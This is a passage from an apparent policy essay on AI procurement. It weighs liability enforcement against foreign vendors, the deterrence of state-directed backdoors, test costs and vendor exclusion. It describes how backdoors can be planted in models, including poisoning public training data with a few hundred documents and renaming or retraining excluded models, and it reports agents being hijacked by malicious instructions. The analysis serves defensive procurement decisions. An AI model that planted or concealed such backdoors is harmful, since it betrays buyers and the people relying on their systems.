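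A fine on a vendor abroad may be impossible to collect. The Product Liability Directive addresses this problem by making the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative liable too. This works well for shipped goods, but a buyer can download a model directly from a foreign server without an importer. Suing abroad is slow, and the vendor's home courts may refuse to enforce a foreign judgment.

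A buyer that can choose its vendors can require a foreign vendor to sell through a firm in the buyer's country that accepts liability. It can also withhold payment or ask for a bond, neither of which depends on a court having jurisdiction over the vendor. None of these measures helps when the buyer downloads a free model or dataset from someone who has no interest in a contract.

### Vendors acting for a state

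A vendor acting for a state may be impossible to deter, even if it is easy to identify and able to pay. If its government values access to the buyer's systems at €100 million, the €15 million fine deters the vendor only if the probability of detection is at least 87 per cent. The government may also reimburse the vendor for the fine. Testing can still catch some of these backdoors before deployment. The alternative is to exclude all vendors from that country.

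Official findings about foreign models don't show how likely such backdoors are. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The Center also criticised the models for repeating Chinese government narratives. These findings are evidence of poor security, which any attacker could exploit, and of political bias. They don't show that DeepSeek planted a backdoor, and the Center didn't report finding one.

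A backdoor in a Chinese model wouldn't necessarily come from the Chinese developer or government either. Outside researchers planted the one in Alibaba's Qwen model described at the start. But a capable state would choose a backdoor that current tests miss.

This is the best argument for exclusion. It holds even if the tests detect no backdoors, and the buyer doesn't have to guess what a foreign government would gain. Exclusion may also be the only cautious choice for a power grid or a defence system, where a single missed backdoor could be disastrous. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble allows EU member states to restrict suppliers on non-technical grounds, and any organisation can set stricter requirements for what it buys.

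A vendor's country of origin is a poor guide to who planted a backdoor, which is a reason to test every vendor. A state can poison public data that vendors in friendly countries use for training, and a few hundred documents may be enough. It can also work through an anonymous account or a company registered in another country. An excluded model can return under another name after someone has converted or retrained it, and few vendors document their models well enough for a buyer to notice. Buyers can use tests in all of these cases, although tests miss some backdoors.

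Blanket exclusion also gives vendors no reason to behave well, because a vendor that is excluded whatever it does loses nothing more by planting a backdoor. Honest vendors from the same country lose their sales too. The threat of exclusion could be a stronger deterrent if buyers excluded vendors only after a backdoor was proven. A government that values its companies' exports might hesitate to order a backdoor if one discovery would close a large market to all of them, but buyers who have already excluded those companies can no longer make that threat.

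The costs depend on how common state-directed backdoors are. Suppose one in 100 components from a certain country has one, and the damage and test are the same as in the running example. Using these components untested costs the buyer an average of €100,000 each. Testing them all lowers this to €60,000, with €20,000 for the test and €40,000 in damage from missed backdoors. Excluding the components is then cheapest if a clean substitute costs less than €60,000 extra. If only one component in 10,000 has a backdoor, the average damage is €1,000, so excluding them is worthwhile only if the substitute costs less than €1,000 extra.

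Nobody outside the governments concerned knows the true share, so buyers have to decide mainly by how much damage they could bear. If a backdoor in a system could do far more than €10 million of damage, buyers have a strong case for excluding vendors under a hostile state's control, even without evidence that those vendors have planted anything. The case is much weaker for ordinary uses, where a buyer can get more protection by testing components from every country and limiting what the finished system can access.
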